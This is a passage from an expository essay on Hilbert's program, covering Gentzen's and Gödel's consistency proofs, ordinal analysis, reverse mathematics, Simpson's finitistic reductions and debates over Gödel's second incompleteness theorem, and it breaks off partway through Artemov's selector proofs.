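Induction up to α for A⁺ therefore gives induction up to ω^α for A. Since PA has induction for all formulas, it can prove induction up to ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every other finite tower. But A⁺ has more quantifiers than A, so each higher tower requires induction for more complicated formulas, and no single proof in PA covers all the towers.

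In a 1943 paper, Gentzen showed without using Gödel's theorem that PA cannot prove induction up to ε₀. He assigned each PA derivation an ordinal value below ε₀ and proved that any derivation of induction up to a given ordinal has a value of at least that ordinal. This is a second proof that PA is incomplete, and the unprovable statement is not about provability.

### Is the proof circular?

Induction up to ε₀ sounds stronger than induction over the natural numbers, so Gentzen may seem to have assumed more than he proved. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky raised a version of this objection in a 2010 lecture, where he suggested that PA might be inconsistent. According to Chow, Voevodsky argued that the usual induction techniques cannot prove Gentzen's principle and that Gentzen justified it only by claiming that it was self-evident.

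Chow replies that Gentzen did give an argument, similar to the one above about exponents that settle, and that it is unremarkable by normal mathematical standards. If the objection is that a consistency proof convinces only when it uses a strictly weaker theory, it rules out all consistency proofs for PA, not just Gentzen's. Rejecting the argument also raises doubts about ordinary analysis. RCA₀, a theory that roughly covers mathematics with computable sets, does not prove Con(PA), but adding the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a first-year analysis result about bounded sequences, makes every axiom of PA provable.

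PA allows induction for formulas with any number of nested quantifiers over all numbers, which a finitist or an intuitionist finds doubtful. Gentzen used induction along a longer ordering, but only for properties that one can check by calculation. The descent he needed is constructive in that one can follow it step by step until it stops.

That answers the charge of circularity but doesn't explain why one should believe that the descent always stops. The general argument relies on phrases like "from some point on", and formalising it for higher towers takes formulas with more and more quantifiers. Someone who doubts those formulas has to see directly that descents end, which gets harder as the towers grow. Ackermann's 1924 dissertation, whose methods Hilbert praised as finite, used induction up to ω^(ω^ω), yet in 1943 Bernays warned Goodstein of "methodological difficulties" at that ordinal.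 In a passage quoted in *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021), the French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki called the certainty of Gentzen's reasoning "essentially a matter of personal psychology". Even so, Gentzen replaced doubt about every formula of arithmetic with doubt about one ordering of finite expressions, which anyone can examine.

### Gödel's functional interpretation

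Gödel's own consistency proof uses abstract functions instead of ordinals. It grew out of his study of Gentzen's work, and the idea it started from can be explained as a game. For a computable function f from numbers to numbers, the claim ∃x ∀y f(x) ≤ f(y) means that f has a smallest value. No general method finds the right x, but a player can defend the claim against an opponent by proposing x = 0 and switching to y whenever the opponent produces a y with f(y) < f(x). Each switch lowers f(x), so the player needs at most f(0) switches. In Gentzen's early proof, a derivation in PA supplies a winning strategy of this kind for its conclusion. Since 0 = 1 has no winning strategy, PA cannot prove it.

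In a 1938 lecture, Gödel recast Gentzen's 1935 proof in terms of functions that compute the player's moves. By 1941 he had a more general method, which he published in 1958. It uses a quantifier-free theory called T, whose objects are numbers, functions of numbers, functions of such functions, and so on. Each formula of Heyting arithmetic becomes a statement of the form "there is an x such that for all y, A(x, y)", where A has no quantifiers and x and y may be functions. From a proof of the formula one can read off a term t and a proof in T of A(t, y). For example:

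- "For every x there is a y with R(x, y)" asks for a function f such that R(x, f(x)) always holds.
- "If ∃x ∀y A(x, y), then ∃u ∀v B(u, v)" asks for two functions. One computes u from x. The other turns any v that refutes B for this u into a y that refutes A for x.

The equation 0 = 1 has no quantifiers, so if Heyting arithmetic proved it, T would prove it too. But T cannot prove it, because every numerical term of T computes to a definite number and T proves only true equations between such terms. Heyting arithmetic is therefore consistent, and PA is too, by the 1933 translation.

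The proof now assumes that every term of T can be computed, which PA cannot prove. T allows primitive recursion in which the values may themselves be functions. For example, let F₀(n) = n + 1, and let Fₖ₊₁(n) be the result of applying Fₖ to n, n times over. Then F₁(n) = 2n and F₂(n) = 2ⁿ × n. The step from Fₖ to Fₖ₊₁ is an operation on functions, so T can define Fₖ by repeating it k times from F₀. Setting k = n gives the function Fₙ(n), which outgrows every primitive recursive function.

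Someone who finds a long ordering of concrete expressions clearer than a hierarchy of abstract functions will prefer Gentzen's proof to Gödel's. Gödel's is further from Hilbert's surveyable signs, but it has proved more useful in ordinary mathematics. *Proof mining*, which extracts numerical bounds from proofs that do not appear to contain any, usually relies on methods derived from Gödel's rather than Gentzen's, according to *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024).

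### Ordinals as a measure of theories

Gentzen's result suggests measuring a theory T by the shortest induction that proves Con(T), but an example due to Kreisel shows that this measure depends on how one describes the ordering. His ordering is the usual order on the natural numbers unless some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T. In that case, the first such number and all later ones come in reverse. If T is consistent, the ordering is therefore the usual one, of length ω. But induction along it proves Con(T) at once, because if T were inconsistent, the reversed numbers would have no least element in this ordering.

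Proof theorists therefore define the *proof-theoretic ordinal* of T as the limit of the computable orderings that T proves to be well-orderings, that is, orderings without infinite descents. For PA it is ε₀. *Ordinal analysis* is the search for these ordinals. Most of it concerns second-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of numbers and is strong enough for analysis. Its subsystems differ in which sets they assume to exist:

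| Theory | Sets it provides | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| ACA₀ | those that arithmetical formulas define | ε₀ |
| ATR₀ | also those reached by repeating such definitions along any well-ordering | Γ₀ |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | those defined with one "for all sets" in front of an arithmetical formula | ψ(Ω_ω) |
| Z₂ | those that any formula of the language defines | ψ_Ω(𝕀_ω) |

To reach Γ₀, let φ₀(β) = ω^β, and let φ₁ list the ordinals with ω^β = β, beginning with ε₀. Each later φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged, and Γ₀ is the first α with φ_α(0) = α. As *From foundations to applications* notes, logicians widely accept Γ₀ as the limit of *predicative* mathematics, which avoids defining a set by reference to a totality that includes it. Beyond Γ₀, proof theorists use *collapsing functions* such as ψ, which use names for very large ordinals to label countable ones.

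These orderings also give a proof of incompleteness without a self-referential sentence. Suppose a sound theory could prove that every computable ordering it proves to be a well-ordering really is one. It could then place all these orderings end to end, add one more element, and prove that the result is a well-ordering. The new ordering would therefore be one of those it was built from, which is impossible because it is longer than all of them combined. Walsh (2021) uses such methods in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* to develop an analogue of Gödel's second theorem for second-order arithmetic.

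### Theorems that PA cannot prove

The ordinal of a theory also limits which programs it can prove halt on every input. The functions Fₖ extend to infinite ordinals, with F_ω(n) = Fₙ(n) and a similar rule at other limit ordinals. If PA proves that a program always halts, some F_α with α < ε₀ bounds its running time. F_ε₀ eventually outgrows each of these functions, so PA cannot prove that a program computing F_ε₀ always halts.

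Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, the statement that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, gives a more elementary proof:

1. Suppose that some primitive recursive sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever.
2. By inserting extra terms, one can slow the descent until no coefficient in the term with index r exceeds r + 1.
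3. Replacing ω with r + 2 in that term gives a sequence of positive numbers, and the Goodstein sequence with the same first number never drops below it.
4. That Goodstein sequence never reaches 0.

PA can carry out this argument. If it also proved Goodstein's theorem, it would prove that no such descent exists, and hence Con(PA). However, for each particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends.

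Goodstein nearly made this discovery himself. In the first version of his paper, submitted in 1942, he said that number theory could not prove his theorem. Bernays, the referee, pointed out that the theorem was about arbitrary descending sequences, which the language of PA cannot express, and Goodstein removed the remark. Rathjen observes that restricting the theorem to primitive recursive sequences would have been enough. *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) adds that Goodstein was more interested in how much of the theorem had a finitist proof.

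Logicians therefore usually date the first natural example to 1977, when Paris and Leo Harrington strengthened Ramsey's theorem. Their statement says that for all e, r and k there is an N such that, however one colours the e-element subsets of {1, …, N} with r colours, there is a set H with these properties:

- all e-element subsets of H have the same colour;
- H has at least k members;
- H has at least as many members as its smallest element.

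The set {3, 7, 20} is large enough to meet the last condition, but {4, 7, 20} is not. PA proves the statement without this condition but not with it, because the required N then grows too fast for PA to prove that it always exists.

Other theorems cannot be proved even in stronger theories. Kruskal's theorem says that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. Freund (2021) shows in *Unprovability in Mathematics* that, even for binary trees, the theorem is unprovable in two natural extensions of PA that can talk about sets but are conservative over PA. For arbitrary trees, the theorem implies that there are no infinite descents below Γ₀, so predicative mathematics cannot prove it. Diana Schmidt derived this fact about Γ₀ in about 1979 and wrote that she knew of no application to proof theory.

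### The frontier

Hilbert had asked for a proof that analysis, here meaning full second-order arithmetic (Z₂), is consistent. In the mid-1990s Toshiyasu Arai and Michael Rathjen analysed subsystems with Π¹₂-comprehension, which allows the definition of a set to use "for all sets" followed by "there is a set". Arai's *An ordinal analysis of Π_N-Collection* (2023) covers all of Z₂ and determines its ordinal as the limit of a sequence of computable ordinals, one for each level of complexity N. ZFC without the power set axiom has the same ordinal.

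Henry Towsner has developed a different approach. The central difficulty is that eliminating a cut on a formula about sets requires functions that transform whole proofs, and then functions that transform those functions. *Proofs that Modify Proofs* (Towsner 2024) represents all these functions as trees of the same kind as proofs. This draft covers Z₂, but it proves only that suitable ordinal bounds exist and gives no notation for them. *Proofs that Modify Proofs, 1/2* (Towsner 2025) works out the notation for a fragment near Π¹₂-comprehension. Towsner describes existing analyses at that level as "notoriously difficult".

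These results do more to measure the strength of Z₂ than to justify the theory. Arai's proof that descents end at level N uses set-existence axioms of the theory whose ordinal that level measures. With ε₀, a doubter can look at the normal forms and try to see why they cannot descend forever. Nobody has yet offered a comparably direct reason for the ordinal of Z₂. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's assessment that no constructive consistency proof for the full theory is in sight still seems fair.

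## How much mathematics can finitary reasoning still justify?

Gentzen and his successors justified strong theories by adding transfinite induction to finitary reasoning. One can instead leave finitary reasoning as it is and ask how much mathematics it can justify. The answer depends on which axioms each theorem needs, and *reverse mathematics*, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson developed at length, is a method for finding them.

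### Deriving axioms from theorems

A proof shows that certain axioms are enough to prove a theorem, but not that they are necessary. To show that an axiom is necessary, one derives it from the theorem in a base theory too weak to prove either. The usual base theory is RCA₀, a weak part of second-order arithmetic that codes real numbers and continuous functions as sets of natural numbers. It guarantees the existence only of sets that can be computed from sets already given, and it allows induction only for Σ1 formulas. RCA₀ proves many theorems of ordinary mathematics, and many others are equivalent over RCA₀ to the main axiom of one of four stronger systems.

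| System | Main axiom | Typical theorem |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | computable sets exist | a continuous function that changes sign has a zero |
| WKL₀ | every infinite binary tree has an infinite path | Heine–Borel: if open intervals cover [0, 1], finitely many of them do |
| ACA₀ | every arithmetical formula defines a set | Bolzano–Weierstrass: every bounded sequence has a convergent subsequence |
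| ATR₀ | one can repeat arithmetical definitions along any well-ordering | of any two countable well-orderings, one is an initial part of the other |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | formulas with one "for all sets" define sets | every closed set of reals is a countable set plus a closed set without isolated points |

The axiom of WKL₀ is *weak König's lemma*. A binary tree is a set of finite strings of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of each of its strings. A path is an infinite sequence whose initial segments all belong to the tree.

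RCA₀ does not prove this lemma. A counterexample is the tree that contains a string s of length n unless some program p < n, run on its own code, outputs digit p of s within n steps. The tree is infinite, because at every length one can choose digits that differ from all these outputs. No program computes a path, because a program p that did would output digit p of the path when run on its own code, which the tree rules out. The computable sets satisfy all the axioms of RCA₀, and they include this tree but no path through it.

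Heine–Borel follows from the lemma. Suppose that the open intervals J₀, J₁, J₂ and so on cover [0, 1].

1. Halve [0, 1] repeatedly, so that each string of length n names one of 2ⁿ equal pieces.
2. Put a string of length n into the tree if none of J₀, …, Jₙ contains its whole piece.
3. The pieces along an infinite path would shrink to a point x. Some Jᵢ contains x and, being open, also contains every small enough piece around x, so the path would leave the tree.
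4. The tree therefore has no path, and by the lemma it is finite. For some n it has no strings of length n, so J₀, …, Jₙ already cover [0, 1].

For the converse, suppose that an infinite tree T has no path.

1. Remove the open middle third of [0, 1], then the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on. Each string again names a closed piece, with 0 for left and 1 for right.
2. Cover [0, 1] with all the removed thirds and, for every string outside T, an open interval slightly wider than its piece but too narrow to touch another piece of the same size.
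3. These intervals cover every point. A point that is never removed lies in an endless sequence of pieces, and since T has no path, one of their strings is outside T.
4. By Heine–Borel, finitely many of the intervals are enough. T contains a string t longer than all the strings they came from. The initial segments of t are also in T, so the left end of t's piece lies in none of these intervals, which is a contradiction.

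A textbook proof can use stronger axioms than the theorem requires. Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, gives the example of Peano's theorem, which states that y′ = f(x, y) has a solution near the starting point if f is continuous. The textbook proof relies on the Ascoli lemma, which is equivalent to ACA₀. After an attempt to derive ACA₀ from Peano's theorem failed, Simpson looked for a proof in WKL₀. He found one, though it is much harder than the usual proof, and then showed that the theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma.

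### Simpson's partial realisation

Simpson made Hilbert's program precise by taking full second-order arithmetic (Z₂) as the mathematics to be justified and, following Tait, PRA as finitary reasoning. The program would succeed if Z₂ were conservative over PRA for Π1 sentences. Gödel's theorem rules this out, since Z₂ proves Con(PA), which PRA cannot prove, but parts of Z₂ can still be conservative over PRA in this sense.

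WKL₀ is one of them. Friedman proved that it is conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", where a calculation can check A. When PRA proves such a sentence, it also proves A(x, f(x)) for some primitive recursive function f. So even if a proof in WKL₀ uses infinite paths that no program can compute, a conclusion of this form comes with a function that a finitist can calculate. Wilfried Sieg later found a primitive recursive procedure that turns WKL₀ proofs of such sentences into PRA proofs, so PRA itself proves the conservation theorem. Simpson's argument needs this, because a reduction that relied on infinite methods would not persuade anyone who doubted them.

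A good deal of mathematics falls inside WKL₀:

- Heine–Borel, and the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum and an integral;
- Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map of a disc to itself leaves some point where it is;
- Gödel's completeness theorem for countable languages;
- the existence of prime ideals in countable commutative rings and of algebraic closures of countable fields;
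- the Hahn–Banach theorem of functional analysis, for separable spaces.

WKL₀ also covers contour integration, a technique from complex analysis that number theorists use. By the conservation theorem, any Π2 statement proved this way also has an elementary proof in PRA. Simpson and Douglas Brown added a form of the Baire category theorem to WKL₀, and the extended system proves more theorems of functional analysis while remaining conservative.

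Finitary reasoning cannot justify the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, the Ascoli lemma or the existence of maximal ideals in countable commutative rings. Each is equivalent to ACA₀, which contains PA and therefore proves Con(PRA). Finitary reasoning cannot justify Goodstein's or Kruskal's theorem either.

### Why the infinite paths can be removed

One proof of Friedman's theorem uses nonstandard models, in which an infinite path can be part of a string that is finite in the model. Suppose PRA does not prove "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)". We want to build a model of WKL₀ in which this sentence is false.

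1. PRA has a countable model M with elements a and b such that b is larger than f(a) for every primitive recursive f, and no y below b satisfies A(a, y). Otherwise PRA would prove, for some f, that there is always a suitable y up to f(x).
2. Cut M off at a place between a and b that has no last element before it. The elements below the cut are the numbers of the new structure. Its sets are the parts below the cut of sets that M treats as finite.
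3. Choose the cut so that any such set whose size is below the cut has only a bounded part there. This is possible because b is so much larger than a. A set with few elements leaves few gaps between a and b, so at least one gap is still enormous, and the cut can go there. Repeating this deals with every set in turn.
4. Let T be an infinite tree in the new structure, and T* the set in M from which it comes. T has strings of every length below the cut. T* must then also contain a string longer than that, together with its initial segments. Otherwise M could define the cut, which is impossible because every bounded set that M can define in this way has a largest element. The part of the long string below the cut is an infinite path through T.
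5. No y in the new structure satisfies A(a, y), so the sentence is false there.

Step 3 also ensures Σ1 induction. Patey and Yokoyama (2016), in *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, use the fact that a cut has this property exactly when it gives a model of WKL₀.

### Ramsey's theorem

By Ramsey's theorem for pairs, if one colours every pair of natural numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. The analogous theorems for triples and for each larger size are equivalent to ACA₀. David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman showed in 1995 that the theorem for pairs is weaker than ACA₀, and Jiayi Liu showed in 2012 that it does not imply weak König's lemma.

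It is not provable in WKL₀ either, because it implies that any division of the natural numbers into finitely many parts has an infinite part. RCA₀ and WKL₀ prove this for any particular number of parts, but not for all numbers of parts at once. The general statement is equivalent to a collection principle called BΣ₂.

Patey and Yokoyama proved that WKL₀ together with Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours is still conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences. This settled a long-standing question and placed the theorem inside Simpson's partial realisation. The same holds for any fixed number of colours, since each case reduces to two colours. But the statement that covers all numbers of colours is strong enough to prove Con(PRA), as follows from *The strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and arbitrarily many colors* (Slaman and Yokoyama, 2017), which determined its arithmetical strength. A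 finitist can therefore use the theorem for 100 colours but not for all numbers of colours at once.

Later work has concentrated on the exact strength of the two-colour theorem. *Conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and well-foundedness* (Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama, 2024) shows that if the theorem implies a sentence of the form "for all sets X, φ(X)", where φ quantifies only over numbers, then that sentence already follows from RCA₀, BΣ₂ and the assumption that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. According to *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem* (Patey, 2026), Hank Hwang proved in 2026 that this assumption is unnecessary. Patey obtained the same result for a theorem about colourings of words, using a core lemma that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proved. This also settled a long-open question about colourings of the nodes of a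 binary tree. The corresponding question for pairs of nodes is still open, but *Π⁰₄ conservation of a Carlson-Simpson lemma for 1-variable words* (Le Houérou and Patey, 2026) had already shown that a generalisation of that theorem is conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences, which is all that Simpson's argument requires.

Some conservation theorems are no use to a finitist. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) proves that adding a reflection scheme to WKL₀ yields no new Π¹₁ theorems, but the proof assumes, in addition to PRA, that Z₂ is Σ1-sound. Anyone who grants this already trusts Z₂ about Π1 sentences and does not need the conservation theorem.

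### Is PRA the right measure?

Simpson considered the objection that Hilbert might have allowed more than PRA, such as the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any primitive recursive function. He replied that such small additions would hardly change which theorems are reducible. His reply seems right for the Ackermann function, but not for Kreisel's account of finitism, which is as strong as PA. ACA₀ is conservative over PA, so on Kreisel's account Bolzano–Weierstrass and Ramsey's theorem for triples would be finitistically reducible too.

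Someone who accepts less than PRA, only the Kalmár elementary functions, can use a weaker base theory called RCA₀*. It replaces Σ1 induction with a more restricted form of induction and an axiom for exponentiation. Adding weak König's lemma to RCA₀* yields no new Π2 theorems. Yokoyama showed that this remains true after also adding Ramsey's theorem for triples, or for tuples of any other fixed length. Without Σ1 induction, an unbounded set can have too few elements to be matched one by one with the natural numbers, which makes infinite homogeneous sets easier to find.

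It follows that RCA₀ is reducible to PRA, and so is RCA₀* with Ramsey's theorem for triples. The two systems combined are not reducible to PRA, because together they contain ACA₀. Whether a finitist may use a theorem therefore depends on what else the finitist uses, and there is no single largest part of mathematics that finitary reasoning can justify.

### How much of Hilbert's aim does this achieve?

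Hilbert wanted to secure all of classical mathematics, including Cantor's set theory. Simpson estimated that at least 85 per cent of existing mathematics fits into systems that are conservative over PRA for Π2 sentences. He gave no count for this figure, and the theorems often have to be restated for countable or separable objects because second-order arithmetic cannot directly represent larger ones. He answered the complaint that his procedure is patchwork by saying that many branches depend on a few existence theorems, and that once these are proved in WKL₀, the rest is routine. He admitted that his approach lacks the "grand sweep" of Hilbert's plan but thought Gödel's theorem made this largely unavoidable.

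The reduction also does not give a finitary consistency proof of WKL₀. WKL₀ contains PRA, so by Gödel's second theorem PRA cannot prove Con(WKL₀). It proves only that WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is. PRA does prove the consistency of the theory of real closed fields, which covers elementary algebra and geometry. Friedman pointed this out in a mailing-list discussion, *Hilbert's program and RCF*. Simpson considered the WKL₀ result more significant progress because WKL₀ contains much more mathematics.

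Suppose a finitist has a WKL₀ proof of a Π1 sentence φ. The conservation theorem guarantees that PRA proves φ. But to infer φ, the finitist would need the principle that whatever PRA proves is true, and on Tait's account a finitist cannot even formulate that principle. The finitist therefore has to convert the WKL₀ proof into a PRA proof and check it, so the length of the PRA proof matters.

In *On Mathematical Instrumentalism* (2005), Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović published results from Ignjatović's 1990 thesis about IΣ₁, the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ₁ formulas. Some theorems of IΣ₁ have proofs in PRA, but only super-exponentially longer ones. Their length can grow like a tower 2^(2^(2^…)) whose height increases with the length of the original proof. A tower of five 2s is already a number with 19,729 digits.

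Eliminating infinite sets from a proof of a Π2 sentence lengthens it only polynomially. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, describe an algorithm that removes both weak König's lemma and Ramsey's theorem for pairs from such proofs, leaving proofs in RCA₀ that are only polynomially longer. The step from RCA₀ to IΣ₁ is also polynomial. Proof length grows as a tower of exponentials only in the last step, which eliminates induction for formulas with a quantifier.

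Over the weaker theory RCA₀*, however, Ramsey's theorem can shorten proofs by tower-sized amounts. Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026) split the theorem into two parts in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*. Call a colouring stable if each number has the same colour with all but finitely many others. The first part, which says that every colouring is stable on some infinite set, is enough to give the tower-sized reduction. The second part is Ramsey's theorem for stable colourings, and doing without it increases proof length only polynomially.

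Simpson answered the objection about difficult proofs by comparing the effort of reproving theorems in WKL₀ to the nineteenth-century work of replacing infinitesimals with limits, which Hilbert took as a model. This does not solve the problem of proof length, because Hilbert wanted finite methods that would let mathematicians carry out proofs "along the same lines", and a proof too long for anyone to write down does not do that. The speed-up theorem concerns the worst case, so many ordinary theorems may have manageable proofs in PRA. When a theorem does not, the finitist knows that a proof exists but cannot use it. The speed-up theorem also supports Hilbert's view that ideal methods are worth having, since he counted short proofs among their advantages.

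### Reductions to other foundations

Solomon Feferman proposed *relativised* Hilbert programs, which reduce a classical theory to one that is acceptable on some other restricted view of mathematics. The proof that the reduction works must still be finitary. Sieg, who spoke of a "generalized Hilbert program", pursued reductions to constructive theories.

| Classical theory | Reduces to | Acceptable to someone who |
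|---|---|---|
| ACA₀ | PA, and so Heyting arithmetic | accepts intuitionistic arithmetic |
| ATR₀ | theories of predicative analysis | accepts the totality of natural numbers, but not that of all sets of them |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | intuitionistic theories of inductive definitions | accepts sets generated step by step by rules |

A simple argument with models reduces ACA₀ to PA. Any model of PA becomes a model of ACA₀ when we add all the sets of numbers that its formulas define. The numbers stay the same, so the same arithmetical sentences are true in both models. ACA₀ therefore proves no arithmetical sentence that PA doesn't already prove.

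Feferman argued that most, if not all, of the mathematics that science uses fits into systems with such reductions. If so, the success of physics is no reason to believe in uncountable sets, though some philosophers have held that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach philosophically more satisfactory than ordinal analysis, and says the significance of ordinal analysis is increasingly questionable for strong theories.

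Simpson granted that these results have great scientific value but denied that they contribute to Hilbert's program. In his view, only finitary statements have a clear meaning in the physical world, so only a reduction to finitary reasoning shows that infinite mathematics is more than a mental game. This is a fair account of why Hilbert gave finitary reasoning a special place. But Hilbert also wanted to answer Brouwer and Weyl, and for that purpose a reduction to Heyting arithmetic works as well as one to PRA and covers more mathematics.

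## Did Gödel's second theorem refute Hilbert's program?

Simpson's reductions recover part of what Hilbert wanted, but most logicians think that Gödel's second theorem rules out the rest. For PA, their argument runs as follows:

1. If there is a finitary proof that PA is consistent, one can carry it out in PA.
2. Con(PA) expresses the consistency of PA, so carrying out that proof in PA would yield a proof of Con(PA).
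3. By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent.
4. Therefore, if PA is consistent, there is no finitary proof that it is.

The conclusion extends to set theory, because a finitary proof that ZFC is consistent would also yield one for PA. Those who reject the conclusion almost always accept Gödel's theorem, but deny either that PA captures every finitary proof or that Con(PA) is the right way to express PA's consistency.

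### Finitary proofs beyond PA

Gödel suggested in 1931 that some finitary proofs might lie outside PA, though he had dropped this idea by 1933. According to *In the Shadow of Incompleteness*, von Neumann and Jacques Herbrand thought that the theorems undermined the program, whereas Gödel and Bernays thought that they left room for proof theory to develop. Hilbert shared the second view. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) quotes his 1934 remark that Gödel's result shows only that one must use the finitary standpoint "in a sharper way".

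Gentzen's consistency proof and Gödel's functional interpretation are the obvious candidates for such a sharper use. Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, points out that Gödel presented his 1958 proof as resting on an extension of the finitary standpoint. By calling it an extension, Gödel conceded that the proof goes beyond the original standpoint. On the accounts of Tait, Parsons, Ganea and Kreisel, finitary reasoning does not go beyond PA, so the first premise holds, and the later proofs meet a looser standard than Hilbert's own.

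### The argument from the first theorem

A separate argument uses only the first incompleteness theorem. Detlefsen's *On an Alleged Refutation of Hilbert's Program Using Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorem* lists Kreisel, Dag Prawitz, Simpson and Craig Smoryński among its proponents. Let F be a formal theory that captures finitary reasoning, and let G be its Gödel sentence. F does not prove G, so G has no finitary proof. Set theory does prove G, because it proves that F is sound. Hilbert had shown, with Fermat's theorem as his example, that a finitary consistency proof for an ideal theory turns that theory's proofs of real statements into finitary ones. A finitary consistency proof for set theory would therefore produce a finitary proof of G, so there can be no such consistency proof.

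This argument still assumes that F captures finitary reasoning, but it does not depend on Con(PA) being the right formula. One could reply that Hilbert required only that ideal methods prove no false real statements, and could allow them to prove truths that finitary reasoning misses. But a finitary proof that set theory meets this weaker demand would again establish G, so the reply works only for someone willing to trust ideal methods without a finitary proof. Zach's narrow reading of "real" is a better defence. If only variable-free formulas are real, then G is not one, and finitary reasoning can settle every real statement by calculation. But the argument from the second theorem still stands on that reading.

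### Which formula expresses consistency?

The second theorem matters to Hilbert only if the unprovable sentence means that PA is consistent. In 1960 Feferman showed how much depends on the way one describes the axioms. Let a number x count as an *axiom\** if it codes an axiom of PA and the axioms of PA with codes up to x are consistent together. If PA is consistent, the axioms\* are exactly the axioms of PA. PA also proves the consistency of any given finite set of its axioms, so it recognises each particular axiom as an axiom\*. And it proves that the axioms\* are consistent:

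1. Suppose that 0 = 1 follows from some axioms\*, and let a be the largest of their codes.
2. The axioms of PA with codes up to a are then inconsistent.
3. By definition, a is therefore not an axiom\*, which is a contradiction.

This gives no reassurance that PA is consistent, because the definition leaves out any axiom that would lead to a contradiction. PA cannot prove that all its axioms are axioms\*, since Con(PA) would follow. Feferman also excluded such cases by showing that the second theorem holds whenever the description of the axioms is a Σ1 formula, which means that a finite search can confirm that something is an axiom. This restriction is reasonable because Hilbert wanted axioms that one can recognise by inspection.

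Detlefsen raised a more philosophical doubt in 1986. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguished Gödel's theorem from the claim that the properties that make a formula a suitable expression of consistency also make it unprovable. The derivability conditions make it unprovable, and Detlefsen found the third, □φ → □□φ, insufficiently justified as a requirement on every formula that expresses provability.

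Some condition is certainly necessary. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the example of the formula "x is provable and x is not 0 = 1", which makes consistency trivial to prove. But this formula violates the second derivability condition, because it would not count 0 = 1 as provable even if 0 = 0 and 0 = 0 → 0 = 1 both were.

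Rosser's formula is a subtler alternative. It disregards a proof if another proof with a smaller code refutes the same conclusion. In the mailing-list message *Forward* (2019), Chow wrote that Detlefsen's reliance on such formulas had not convinced him that anything was wrong with Con(PA). The philosopher Riki Heck observed in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that Robinson arithmetic proves that even some inconsistent theories are consistent in Rosser's sense, so the formula does not answer Hilbert's question.

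### Willard's self-verifying theories

Some very weak theories prove their own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard began constructing such theories in 1993. They use subtraction and division as basic operations, so they can express "x × y = z" as a statement about dividing z, but they do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's proof depends on operations such as substitution, which can turn small codes into much larger ones, and these theories cannot prove that the larger codes always exist. Willard used the diagonal lemma to add an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, has no proof of a contradiction. He then had to show, by an argument outside the theory, that the theory with this axiom is consistent.

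These theories can still contain every Π1 theorem of PA, suitably rewritten. But their consistency axiom covers only cut-free proofs. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) notes that notions of consistency, such as cut-free consistency, behave differently over different base theories. Eliminating cuts can make a proof enormously longer, and a theory without multiplication cannot prove that the longer proof exists. It therefore cannot rule out an ordinary contradiction by ruling out a cut-free one. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard had to give up even the claim that every number has a successor. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, had shown that this was necessary.

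Willard's results show where the second theorem stops applying, but they don't help Hilbert's program. Finitary arithmetic includes multiplication on all the usual accounts, and a theory that has its own consistency as an axiom gives a doubter no new reason to believe that it is consistent.

### Artemov's selector proofs

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA proves its own consistency, though not in the form of Con(PA). He compares consistency with complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. Expressing this principle in PA requires a separate sentence for each formula ψ. Textbooks give one method for proving all these sentences, which is to apply ordinary induction to "ψ holds of all numbers below x". Artemov likewise regards the consistency of PA as an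 infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defines a *selector proof* of a series F₀, F₁, F₂, … in PA as a pair consisting of

- a *selector*, a primitive recursive function s such that s(n) is a proof of Fₙ in PA;
- a *verifier*, a single proof in PA that s does this for every n.

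The verifier is essential because PA, if consistent, proves each sentence in the consistency series by calculation, just as it confirms Goldbach's conjecture for any even number one tests. In *Provability of Consistency*, a 2019 debate on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow objected that a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by any means would then make it finitarily provable. But even if the conjecture is true, PA may be unable to prove that it confirms every case, so there may be no verifier.

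For consistency, the selector works as follows. Take any derivation D in PA.

1. D contains finitely many formulas, so one can calculate an n such that they are all Σn or simpler.
2. For this n, PA has a partial truth predicate Trₙ, and it proves that every axiom in D satisfies Trₙ.
3. PA also proves that the rules of inference preserve Trₙ. Going through D line by line, one obtains a proof in PA that every formula in D satisfies Trₙ.
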